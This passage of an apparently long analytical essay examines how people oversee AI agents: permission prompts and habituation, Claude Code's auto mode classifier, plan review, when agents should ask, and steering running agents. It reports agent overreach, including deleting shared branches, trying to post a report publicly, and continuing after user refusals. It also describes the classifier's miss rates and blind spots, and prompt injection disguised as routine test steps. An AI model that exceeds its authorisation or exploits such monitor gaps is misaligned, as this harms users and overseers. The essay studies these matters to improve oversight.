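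Fan-out falls further when users lose context. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study liked the idea of leaving agents to run, but found it hard to pick up a task again. One said that if they didn't check immediately, "it's hard for me to go back". If the user needs an extra minute to work out what an agent has done, interaction time rises from 2 minutes to 3 and fan-out falls from six to 4.3, even without queues. A short, accurate summary of what has changed since the last visit could save some of that minute.

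Neglect time is harder to estimate. An agent may run for 10 minutes without asking for anything but make its first serious mistake after 4. If the user should have checked at that point, the neglect time is 4 minutes and the fan-out is three. Users can easily see how long an agent runs, but not how long it runs correctly, especially when its errors are silent, like the defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Users who decide how many agents to run based on how often the agents ask for help will therefore tend to run too many.

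## Approving plans and single actions

A user running several agents will notice some mistakes too late. Plan reviews can prevent this by making an agent wait for the user's answer before it starts work, and permission prompts by making it wait before a single action. But people don't always check the plan or action before they answer.

### Warnings people have seen before

People pay less attention to a signal that keeps appearing without consequences. Psychologists call this habituation, and security researchers encountered it long before agents existed. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues found that phone users paid limited attention to the permissions apps requested and had a limited understanding of them. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013), a large field study of browser security warnings, is part of a body of research showing that a warning's presentation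 changes how people respond. *Let the Agent Do It?* reviews this work and also cites evidence that repeated exposure to a warning reduces attention.

The same pattern appears in that paper's survey, in which 107 software practitioners answered questions about permission prompts. Respondents could choose several answers, and 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the real share is probably higher because the answers are self-reported. One developer complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

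Reading a prompt carefully doesn't always help, because many prompts show a command without its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine, though approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper examines 290 reports about agents and files. An uninformative prompt played a part in 31 of them, and actions ran under auto-approve in 80.

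### 97% of prompts and 39% of plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%.

People can review commands carefully and still approve nearly all of them. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who makes no mistakes will approve 99.9%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. People also have more to disagree with in a plan than in a single command, so the gap between 3% and 39% doesn't measure how much more carefully they read plans.

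Many users had already stopped answering some or all of the prompts, so in practice the alternative to an automated check was often no check. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

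### An experiment with a planted command

To measure whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

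The testers refused the commands 13.6% of the time, while the AI reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
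| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Requiring commands to pass both checks would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6%. Adding an ordinary prompt on top of the classifier would therefore have made almost no difference here.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the number of prompts that came before the dangerous one. If it didn't, the lower rate may instead reflect testers who click quickly and so get through more prompts.

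About five in six testers approved the command even when it appeared early, before they had seen many prompts, so fatigue within the session can't explain most of those misses. Some testers may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, and others may not have understood the command.

### How auto mode replaces the prompt

The engineering post describes how auto mode decides whether an action may run.

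1. The agent requests a tool call, and the harness compares it with fixed rules. Actions that only read or search go ahead. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed, but auto mode sets aside very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control, the system that records changes to code.
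3. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services, go to the classifier. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. The agent therefore can't talk it into approving something.
4. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it considers the same evidence again, this time with written reasoning.
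5. If it still objects, the harness refuses the call and gives the agent the reason. It also tells the agent to look for a safer way and not to work around the refusal.
6. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running without a screen on which to ask anyone, it stops.

A separate detector scans web pages, files and other tool results for prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to take control of the agent). If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning before the agent reads the text.

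The classifier has to assess both whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent prepared to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. When the classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually identified the danger but treated a vague request, or an earlier approval of something similar, as permission.

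### Ten dangerous commands in 10,000

Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous. If permission prompts stop 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode stops 89%, as in the test, about 8.6 of the ten would run with permission prompts and about 1.1 with auto mode.

These figures leave out the harmless commands that each check stops. In an earlier test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, it would stop about 40 of the 9,990 harmless commands in the example.

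| Check | Dangerous commands that run | Harmless commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Permission prompts, average in the test | 8.6 | Not reported |
| Permission prompts, after 50 prompts | 9.5 | Not reported |
| Auto mode | 1.1 | About 40 |
| Blocking every command | 0 | 9,990 |

Catch rate alone doesn't show which check is best, because a check that blocks everything catches every dangerous command but is useless. In this example, auto mode would block about 49 commands, and only nine of those blocks would be right. The wrong blocks are tolerable because the agent deals with them, usually by trying another way, and the user may never notice. Prompts take up the user's time even when every answer is correct. At five seconds each, 10,000 prompts take almost 14 hours.

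The classifier's second stage makes it block fewer harmless actions but miss more actions that the user didn't want. Anthropic tested the two stages on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of those cases and blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. With the second stage added, the classifier missed 17% and blocked 0.4%.

In the example, the second stage lets through about one more dangerous command (1.7 instead of 0.7) but avoids about 809 false blocks. It is worth having if a dangerous command does less harm than roughly 780 false blocks. If each false block wastes 20 seconds, that is a little over four hours of lost time. Overwriting a scratch file does less harm than that, but deleting a production database could do far more.

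### How far the comparison holds

The experiment is strong evidence that the testers' prompts were a weak check, but weaker evidence about human approval in general. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it has an interest in agents that run longer without stopping. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review.

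The testers had none of their own work at stake and, more importantly, hadn't chosen the goal. Someone working on their own project knows whether they meant the shared branches or the local ones, a kind of judgement that is hard for the classifier. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the testers may have had very little need for this knowledge.

The comparison was also limited to ordinary prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, while plans and file edits come with much more information. A prompt that explained a command's effect might have done better.

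People did much better in a study with clearer prompts, though it differed in other ways too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. They blocked 68% if we exclude a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of them allowed and many travellers would welcome.

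People can clearly catch more than 14% of unwanted actions under some conditions, but Yan's study doesn't show that plain language raises the catch rate from 14% to 60%. Unwanted actions made up more than a third of its prompts, participants had no other work to do, and 18 prompts are probably too few for habituation to set in.

In another of Yan's groups, a model approved eight harmless actions and asked the user about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. This group saw fewer pointless prompts but blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, slightly fewer than people who were asked about every action. Removing prompts may help more over a long working day. In a simulation that assumed people tire as prompts accumulate, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that fewer prompts help only if the important ones remain.

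Anthropic's evidence from real use is limited in a different way, because it covers only sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and only from accounts that allow their data to be used this way. A model rated how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

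These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode causes more harm overall. If the safety systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, the harmful ones would number 0.63 per 1,000 in manual mode and 0.72 per 1,000 in auto mode, so auto mode would be slightly worse. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

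Outside tests of auto mode have had mixed results. In a two-week project, the safety company Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection and found that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode and with permissions bypassed, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks.

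Auto mode seems to do much worse when a request is ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested it in April, and Yan reports that it missed some actions beyond the user's authority. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites external testing that found a miss rate as high as 81%, with 36.8% of actions outside the classifier's scope. These tests came before the changes Anthropic described in August. Still, a classifier that catches 89% of clearly dangerous commands may catch far fewer when the danger depends on what the user meant.

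Anthropic bases its case for auto mode on how typical users behave. It concedes in its engineering post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In one example it gives from its own staff's use, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked it.

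In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation, especially on prompt injection. A malicious software package could present a harmful command as a normal step in running the tests, and he doesn't see how any classifier would recognise it. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

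For ordinary coding, the evidence favours auto mode over approving actions out of habit. There is less evidence about other work, and the published data cover only Claude Code. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version extended this to every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on the same three plans in most Claude apps, where people may be sending messages or handling documents.

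### Does a rejected plan mean a detected error?

A user who rejects 39% of plans may be finding many errors, or may often want something different. If the museum agent proposes a 2 p.m. visit and the user prefers 3 p.m., rejecting the plan is a good use of the review even though the plan contains no mistake. To find out whether people detect flawed plans, researchers have to know which plans are flawed.

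He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested plan editing and step-by-step correction with 248 people and six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old at the time. It wrote correct plans for three tasks and flawed plans for the other three. Some participants could edit the plans and some could not. In each group, some could correct the agent's actions one at a time, while for others the actions ran automatically.

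The table covers the 63 participants who could not change the plan or the actions. The researchers asked these participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm | Correct | 94% | 95% |
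| Flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of participants trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the correct ones, so trust was almost unrelated to whether the plan was right. He et al. suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look plausible. One participant said the default plans "looked fine".

Some of this trust was justified, since the agent completed the credit card task 78% of the time despite the flaw in its plan. The researchers still count trust in that plan as an error. Trusting the plan for the currency task was more clearly a mistake. It put two transactions in one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one. The tutorial had explained this limit.

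Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust more accurate. It raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but lowered it on the alarm task, where the plan was already correct, from about 92% to 79%. Across all six tasks, the agent succeeded 54% of the time without user involvement and 56% when people could change both the plan and the actions, but this difference wasn't reliable. People who were more involved also found the work more demanding and felt less confident.

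The trip to Japan shows why checking the plan isn't enough. The plan was correct, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from 6% to 23% when users could check each action. Approving single actions can therefore help when an error first appears in an action and the user can see what the agent has chosen. An agent may also depart from its plan, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found in coding sessions.

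The experiment by He and colleagues probably understates the value of plan review today. Current models write better plans, and real users have preferences that the agent can't know. Each task in the experiment had a fixed correct answer, so participants couldn't improve a good plan by adapting it to their preferences. The 39% rejection rate in Claude Code may largely reflect users making such changes. If so, it is a good reason to keep plan review, but not evidence that users notice when a plan won't work.

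### Which decisions merit a prompt

A prompt is worthwhile when the harm it prevents, on average, costs more than the interruption:

*p × d × L > c*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *d* is the chance that the user notices at the prompt, *L* is the irreversible loss, and *c* is the cost of interrupting the user. Suppose two nonrefundable museum tickets cost $60. If the agent has a 5% chance of booking the wrong ones and the user would notice half the time, the prompt saves $1.50 on average. Fifteen seconds of attention at $30 an hour costs about 13 cents, so the agent should ask.

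If a routine command has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong and the user catches 13.6% of mistakes, the same interruption is worth its cost only when a mistake would lose more than about $900. If the user catches only 5% of mistakes, the loss would have to exceed $2,500. Each unnecessary prompt may also make the user less likely to notice the next real mistake, which would raise the prompt's full cost above 13 cents.

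| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Run it, such as renaming a draft | Run it after an automated check, such as sending a routine reply |
| **High stakes** | Save a copy, check it automatically and show the change, such as editing a price list | Ask first, such as making a large payment or deleting the only backup |

In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 98.1% of software practitioners were more willing to grant an agent read-only access, and 69.2% were less willing to let it delete files. But the type of action is a rough guide to risk, since deleting a file is harmless if the user can restore it. The paper therefore recommends that prompts show whether the user can reverse an action and how.

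The stakes should include the combined effect of related actions. An agent that needs approval for payments over $50 could spend $100 without approval by making ten payments of $10. In the tests for *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attack that split a payment into small pieces always succeeded when there was no limit on the total and never succeeded when there was one.

If users would never want an action, the harness should block it, because they might approve it by mistake if prompted. In Yan's study, 35 participants set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions that these rules then prompted them about. Auto mode always blocks some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to leave the mode or run the command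 themselves.

A refusal also needs a clear scope. After one developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working. The developer couldn't tell whether its new method respected the limits they had set. The paper recommends letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Without that choice, if someone buying museum tickets refuses to pay one reseller, the agent may soon ask to pay another.

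## When the agent pauses and asks

Certain types of action, such as payments, trigger a permission prompt whether or not there is any doubt about them. An agent can also stop to ask a question because the user's answer might change what it does next. If the museum has sold out of Saturday afternoon tickets, for example, the agent could ask about Saturday morning instead of guessing. Such a question lets the user step in before the agent makes a mistake, provided the agent asks at the right moment.

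### Act, ask or do nothing

The classic account of when an agent should ask is Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program, LookOut, read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then create an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

Horvitz gives each possible outcome a value between 0 and 1, and the program picks the option with the highest expected value. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the meeting, then:

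*expected value of acting = p × value if wanted + (1 − p) × value if unwanted*

The calculation for the other two options has the same form. Suppose the values are as follows:

| | User wants a meeting | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Create the appointment | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With these values, LookOut should do nothing if *p* is below 33%, ask if it is between 33% and 71%, and act if it is above 71%. The thresholds also depend on what the user is doing, because an unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work. If that lowers the unwanted window's value from 0.2 to 0, the threshold for acting rises from 71% to 78%.

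LookOut's question disappeared if the user didn't answer, which did little harm because the user could carry on by hand. But an agent that gets no answer has to wait or guess. Horvitz also recommends "doing less" when the program is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, a browser agent could put the tickets in the basket without paying.

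### A rule for asking

For an agent that will otherwise carry on, the rule for permission prompts is simpler and also works for questions:

*ask when p × q × L > c*

Here *q* is the chance that the user's answer prevents the error. As before, *p* is the chance of the error, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of the interruption.

Suppose *p* is 0.05, *q* is 0.5 and *c* is 3 minutes, including the time the user needs to get back to other work. If the error would waste 40 minutes, asking saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 40 = 1 minute on average, which is less than *c*, so the agent should continue. If the error would waste 400 minutes, asking saves 10 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. Asking and continuing break even when the error would waste 120 minutes.

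The agent is 95% sure in both cases, so a rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" would have it continue in both. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise fixed thresholds like this for ignoring how much is at stake.

Now suppose users approve without reading, so that *q* falls to 0.1. In the 400-minute case, asking reduces the expected loss only from 20 minutes to 18, which no longer justifies a 3-minute interruption. But a careless click takes less time than a careful answer. If it takes ten seconds, asking is worthwhile again under the rule, even though it prevents only one error in ten. In either case, most of the risk remains, so the agent needs another safeguard, such as a saved copy or a limit it cannot exceed.

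The agent also has to estimate *p*. This may be the hardest part, because agents often miss their own errors, as Kumar and colleagues' desktop agent did.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method for deciding when an agent should ask the user a question. A language model lists what the user might have meant and how likely each meaning is. It then simulates the user's answer under each meaning and estimates how much the answer would improve the agent's next action. The agent asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the drawbacks of asking. In household planning tasks with language models playing the users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

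REVOIR asks less when the user can easily correct the agent afterwards. This makes sense only if the user notices the error. Suppose an error wastes 5 minutes if the user notices it and 400 if not. If users always notice, asking saves less than ten seconds on average. If they notice 39% of the time, the share of silent defects that participants resolved in the Python experiment, the average loss per error is about 246 minutes and asking saves about 6 minutes.

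### When an answer still helps

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value. The researchers removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it at a set point while the agent was working. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded when the missing information was about the goal.

| When the information arrived | Tool-use tasks | Code-repair tasks |
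|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 46% |

In the tool-use tasks, which took 6 to 20 actions, the answer helped little unless it came almost immediately. In code repair, it still helped near the end. According to the paper's abstract, any clarification after the midpoint makes the agent do worse than no clarification would, but the code-repair results contradict this. Each column covers only about 20 combinations of task and model, so the variation within it may be due to chance.

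In the tool-use tasks, information about which data to use lost its value more slowly and was still slightly useful at the halfway point. An agent should therefore find out what the user wants in its first few actions, but it can often search before asking where to find something.

### Predicting when users will step in

An agent could also learn when to ask by training on moments when users took control. Guo and colleagues trained models to do this on CowCorpus, their recordings of people sharing web tasks with an agent. At each step, the model receives the earlier actions, a screenshot, a structured text version of the page and the agent's proposed action. It then outputs a decision either to ask the user or to let the agent continue.

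Training raised the share of steps that the models classified correctly from 23.9% to 85.3% for Gemma 27B and from 18.3% to 81.7% for LLaVA 8B. The paper reports these gains as 61.4% to 63.4%, but they are percentage points. They are also weak evidence of skill. Users intervened at only about one step in seven, so a model that never asks would also be right 85.3% of the time.

The published rates imply that the trained Gemma model asked at 16 of the 251 test steps, was right to ask at 8 of them, and missed 29 of the 37 interventions. Before training, it had caught 34 of the 37, but it had asked at nearly every step.

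Because accuracy rewards silence, the researchers also used a timing score:

*timing score = σ(hit − 0.2 × sum of d²) / σ(1)*

*Hit* is 1 if the model asks at exactly the step where the user intervened, and 0 otherwise. For each false alarm before that step, *d* is how many steps early it came. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−x) keeps the result between 0 and 1, and dividing by σ(1) gives a perfect prediction a score of 1.

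Suppose the museum user takes over at step 4, and the model asks at steps 2 and 4. The question at step 4 is a hit, but the one at step 2 is a false alarm two steps early, which subtracts 0.2 × 2² = 0.8. The score is σ(0.2)/σ(1), or about 0.75.

Training raised Gemma's score from 0.187 to 0.303 and LLaVA's from 0.017 to 0.201. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.293 without special training, only 0.01 below the trained Gemma. The published formula seems incomplete. It would give a model that never asks a score of 0.68, but the paper lists that model's score as zero, so the researchers presumably penalised missed interventions in a way the formula doesn't show.

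For a live test, Guo and colleagues built versions of the LLaVA model into a browser agent that asked users to step in only when the model predicted they would. Sixteen people tried it, four from the original group of 20 and 12 newcomers. Their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than those the original group had given the earlier agent. The figure averages six questions about topics such as control, effort and speed, though Guo and colleagues describe it as a rise in usefulness.

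The study can't establish the paper's claim that the improvement came entirely from predicting interventions, because the newcomers had never used the earlier agent and nobody tried an agent that asked equally rarely but at random moments. People may have just liked being asked less. The ratings also don't show whether users caught more errors.

A model could predict perfectly when users step in and still ask at the wrong times. If users catch four of ten serious mistakes, the training data label the other six as moments to continue. A model that reproduced these decisions exactly would not ask at those six, where users most needed help. It would also learn to ask in situations where users had taken over only out of impatience.

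### Pausing at choices the user can't see

In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) began by studying the choices that users miss. They gave four blind and low-vision people a browser agent for a week. The agent reported completing 484 tasks but had completed only 189 correctly. In 182 of the others, the request had left a choice open. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several equally cheap flavours without mentioning the rest. The researchers interviewed participants about such cases and found that they had been unaware of other valid options in 95% of them.

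A model could not have learned to pause there from any record of these users' interventions. The researchers then built Morae, an agent that looks for open choices on the page.

1. It first takes the steps needed to reveal the options, such as sorting products by price.
2. It generates questions about what the request leaves open, such as whether several products match, and tries to answer them from the page and its earlier actions.
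3. If a choice is open but the page doesn't yet show enough to decide, it gathers more details.
4. If the details are sufficient, it pauses and shows the options in a form that screen readers can use, with any default values marked. If no choice is open, it continues.

The researchers compared Morae with Operator on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause. On those, an agent succeeded if it paused at exactly the right step.

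| | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Success when a pause was needed | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Success when no pause was needed | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| Share of pauses that were correct | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Share of needed pauses that the agent made | 69.8% | 59.1% |

Overall, Morae succeeded slightly more often than Operator, at 55.2% against 53.1%. This lead depends on the even split. In the field study, annotators found an open choice in about 32% of feasible requests, and with that mix the same rates would put Operator ahead, at about 54% to 51%. Whether Morae's approach is better therefore depends on how often a request leaves a choice open and how much the user cares about that choice.

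Ten other blind and low-vision people then tried both agents. With Morae, they made an average of 4.0 choices that matched their preferences, compared with 3.0 with Operator, and completed 5.5 tasks instead of 3.9. They also took longer, at 129 seconds instead of 87. Some of Morae's advantage probably came from its sounds and its compatibility with screen readers, since Operator showed its browser as a stream of images. Sighted users can see more of the options, but they also overlook some, like the participant who accepted the agent's choice of bin bags.

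### A monitor for coding agents

An agent that waits until something visibly goes wrong may ask too late. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Half had made their decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12, but the first visible failure came around step 16.

The HiSentinel monitor checks each of the agent's actions before it runs. It can allow the action, withhold it and tell the agent what to fix, or pause and ask the user a question.

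To create the training data, GPT-5.5 was given recorded coding sessions and judged whether stepping in at various points, based partly on what happened next, would have made the task more likely to succeed. Human reviewers rejected a quarter of the interventions it proposed, often because the agent was already correcting itself. A larger model that was also given the outcomes then helped train the monitor to make similar judgements without them.

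This is closer to when someone *should* step in, but it is still a judgement, because each recording shows only what happened without an intervention. Pauses were rare in the recordings, so the researchers added examples from SWE-chat in which a coding agent had asked its user a question. The monitor therefore learned partly from when an existing agent asked questions.

The coding model Qwen3-Coder solved 22 of 50 tasks with the monitor and 15 without it. On 100 tasks with missing details, it solved 33 with the monitor and 23 without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, solved three more tasks in each set with the monitor.

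In the 50 Qwen3-Coder tasks, the monitor intervened 242 times, or about five times per task. The researchers rated 109 interventions as helpful, 106 as neutral and 27 as harmful. A person would probably find five interruptions per task tiresome, but the monitor's corrections go only to the agent, which can ignore a bad one with little harm.

The study provides little evidence about how people would respond to the questions, because a language model played the user. It had the full task description and gave short answers based on it. Real users may be in a meeting, misunderstand the question or not have decided yet.

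The three systems would miss different errors because they base their decisions on different things.

| System | Basis for pausing | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| CowCorpus model | Users took over in similar situations | Errors that users didn't notice |
| Morae | The request leaves a choice open | Errors where the request was clear |
| HiSentinel | Stepping in seems likely to help complete the task | Preferences that don't affect whether the task counts as complete |

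### What a useful question contains

If the museum agent asks only "How should I proceed?", the question is no more use than a vague alert. A better question would be:

"Saturday at 2 p.m. is sold out. Should I book Saturday at 4 p.m. or Sunday at 2 p.m.? Both cost $60, and the museum's calendar shows six places left on Saturday. If you don't answer, I'll leave the Saturday tickets in the basket without paying. The basket expires at 11:40."

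When an agent pauses to ask the user something, it should state the *choice* so that the user can answer in one word. It should also give the *evidence* that led it to ask, so that the user can check its reasons and catch mistakes such as a misread calendar. Finally, it should state the *default*, which is what it will do if the user doesn't answer. For a payment or a deletion, the default should be to hold off, because otherwise the agent would treat silence as approval. For a file name, the agent can pick one and carry on.

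If the agent states the *consequence of delay*, the user can decide whether to finish their email before answering. This matters more when several agents are waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example with two coding agents. One asks which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, and the other asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The questions alone don't show which is more urgent. If the checkout goes live in an hour and the report is due on Friday, the user should answer the question about discounts first.

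Their mathematical model has separate penalties for notifying the user, answering and waiting. In this model, an agent with other work to do may benefit from asking early, because it can continue with that work until the answer arrives. The checkout agent could build the payment form while it waits.

### Too many questions or silent guesses

An agent can sometimes find the answer itself, for example in old emails. In Wang and colleagues' model, the chance that the next search succeeds after *k* failed ones is:

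*r × s × (1 − s)^k / (1 − r + r × (1 − s)^k)*

Here *r* is the chance that the records contain the answer, and *s* is the chance that one search finds it if they do. If *r* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure, the next search has a 21% chance, and after three failures, 8%. The agent should try a few times, then ask. It can also keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer before the person replies.

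Models differ widely in how often they ask. Gulati and colleagues gave three older models office tasks with missing information and a tool for questioning a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. They call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier. That seems harsh because every task lacked information, although an agent could complete some of them anyway.

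GPT-5.2 asked questions more often than Claude but succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with Claude's 11%. The researchers suggest that the quality of the questions may matter more than their number. Yet in their examples, GPT-5.2 asked the more specific questions, such as whether to use the first quarter of the financial year or the calendar year. GPT-5.2 may have been worse at the tasks themselves. Both models also tended to ask late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session, and Claude asked its first halfway through.

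Users notice every unnecessary question, but like the blind and low-vision participants, they often don't know when an agent has guessed. A company that relies on complaints to decide how often its agent should ask will therefore hear too much about questions and too little about guesses. It could correct for this by checking a sample of finished tasks for choices the agent made without telling the user.

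If a choice is easy to reverse, such as the layout of a report, an agent can also pick the option the user most likely wants, carry on and list the assumption at the top of its summary. The user then doesn't have to stop work to answer a question. The agent should still ask before it buys something like non-refundable tickets.

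## Redirecting an agent and taking over from it

Users also change their minds or spot mistakes while the agent is working and hasn't asked them anything. For example, a user might see a reseller's name on the screen and send the message "use the museum's own site, not a reseller". The harness determines when the agent reads that message, and even a short delay can let the purchase go through, so that the user has to ask for a refund.

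### When the agent reads a message

Suppose the agent has put two tickets in the reseller's basket, and the message arrives while it is running a tool call that fills in the buyer's details. Its next call will pay for the tickets.

If the harness queues messages until the turn ends, the agent fills in the form, pays and reports success before it reads the correction. If the harness delivers messages between tool calls, the agent finishes the form, reads the correction and can skip the payment. If the harness interrupts the agent at once and then sends the message, the agent stops partway through the form.

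| Design | What the agent has done when it reads the message | What it remembers | What may still be running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue until the turn ends | Everything it planned, including the payment | The whole task, with the purchase marked as finished | Processes it started and left running |
| Read between tool calls | The calls already under way | The task so far, with a note on any skipped calls | Background processes, such as a script that watches prices |
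| Interrupt, then send | Part of the current call | The task so far, if the harness records what it cut off | Background processes, and requests that have reached a website |

Claude Code normally reads the user's messages between tool calls, but the user can press Escape to send any waiting messages immediately. According to Anthropic's *interactive mode* documentation, a message stays grey until Claude starts responding to it, so the user can see whether Claude has received it.

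The shortcut Ctrl+Enter also sends waiting messages immediately, but it often doesn't stop what Claude is doing. If Claude is running a shell command that can move to the background, the command keeps running there while Claude reads the message. This helps when the user wants to add a remark during a long test run. But if the command is a script that buys tickets, it may still pay a reseller while Claude is reading the user's message not to use one.

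OpenClaw's *Steering queue* sets out more detailed rules for OpenClaw, an agent that people can message through apps such as Telegram. The model may request several tool calls at once. If the harness runs them one after another, the first always runs, but a waiting message makes the harness skip any others that haven't started. The model receives a note for each skipped call saying that it did not run. If the harness runs the calls in parallel, they all start together, so the message can't prevent any of them. A "Send now" link can interrupt some running tools, but a command the agent has already put in the background continues.

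Several people can steer the same OpenClaw agent. If Bob sends a message during a turn that Alice started, the agent keeps Alice's permissions, so Bob can influence actions that he couldn't have carried out himself. The operator can turn this off.

### Different defaults

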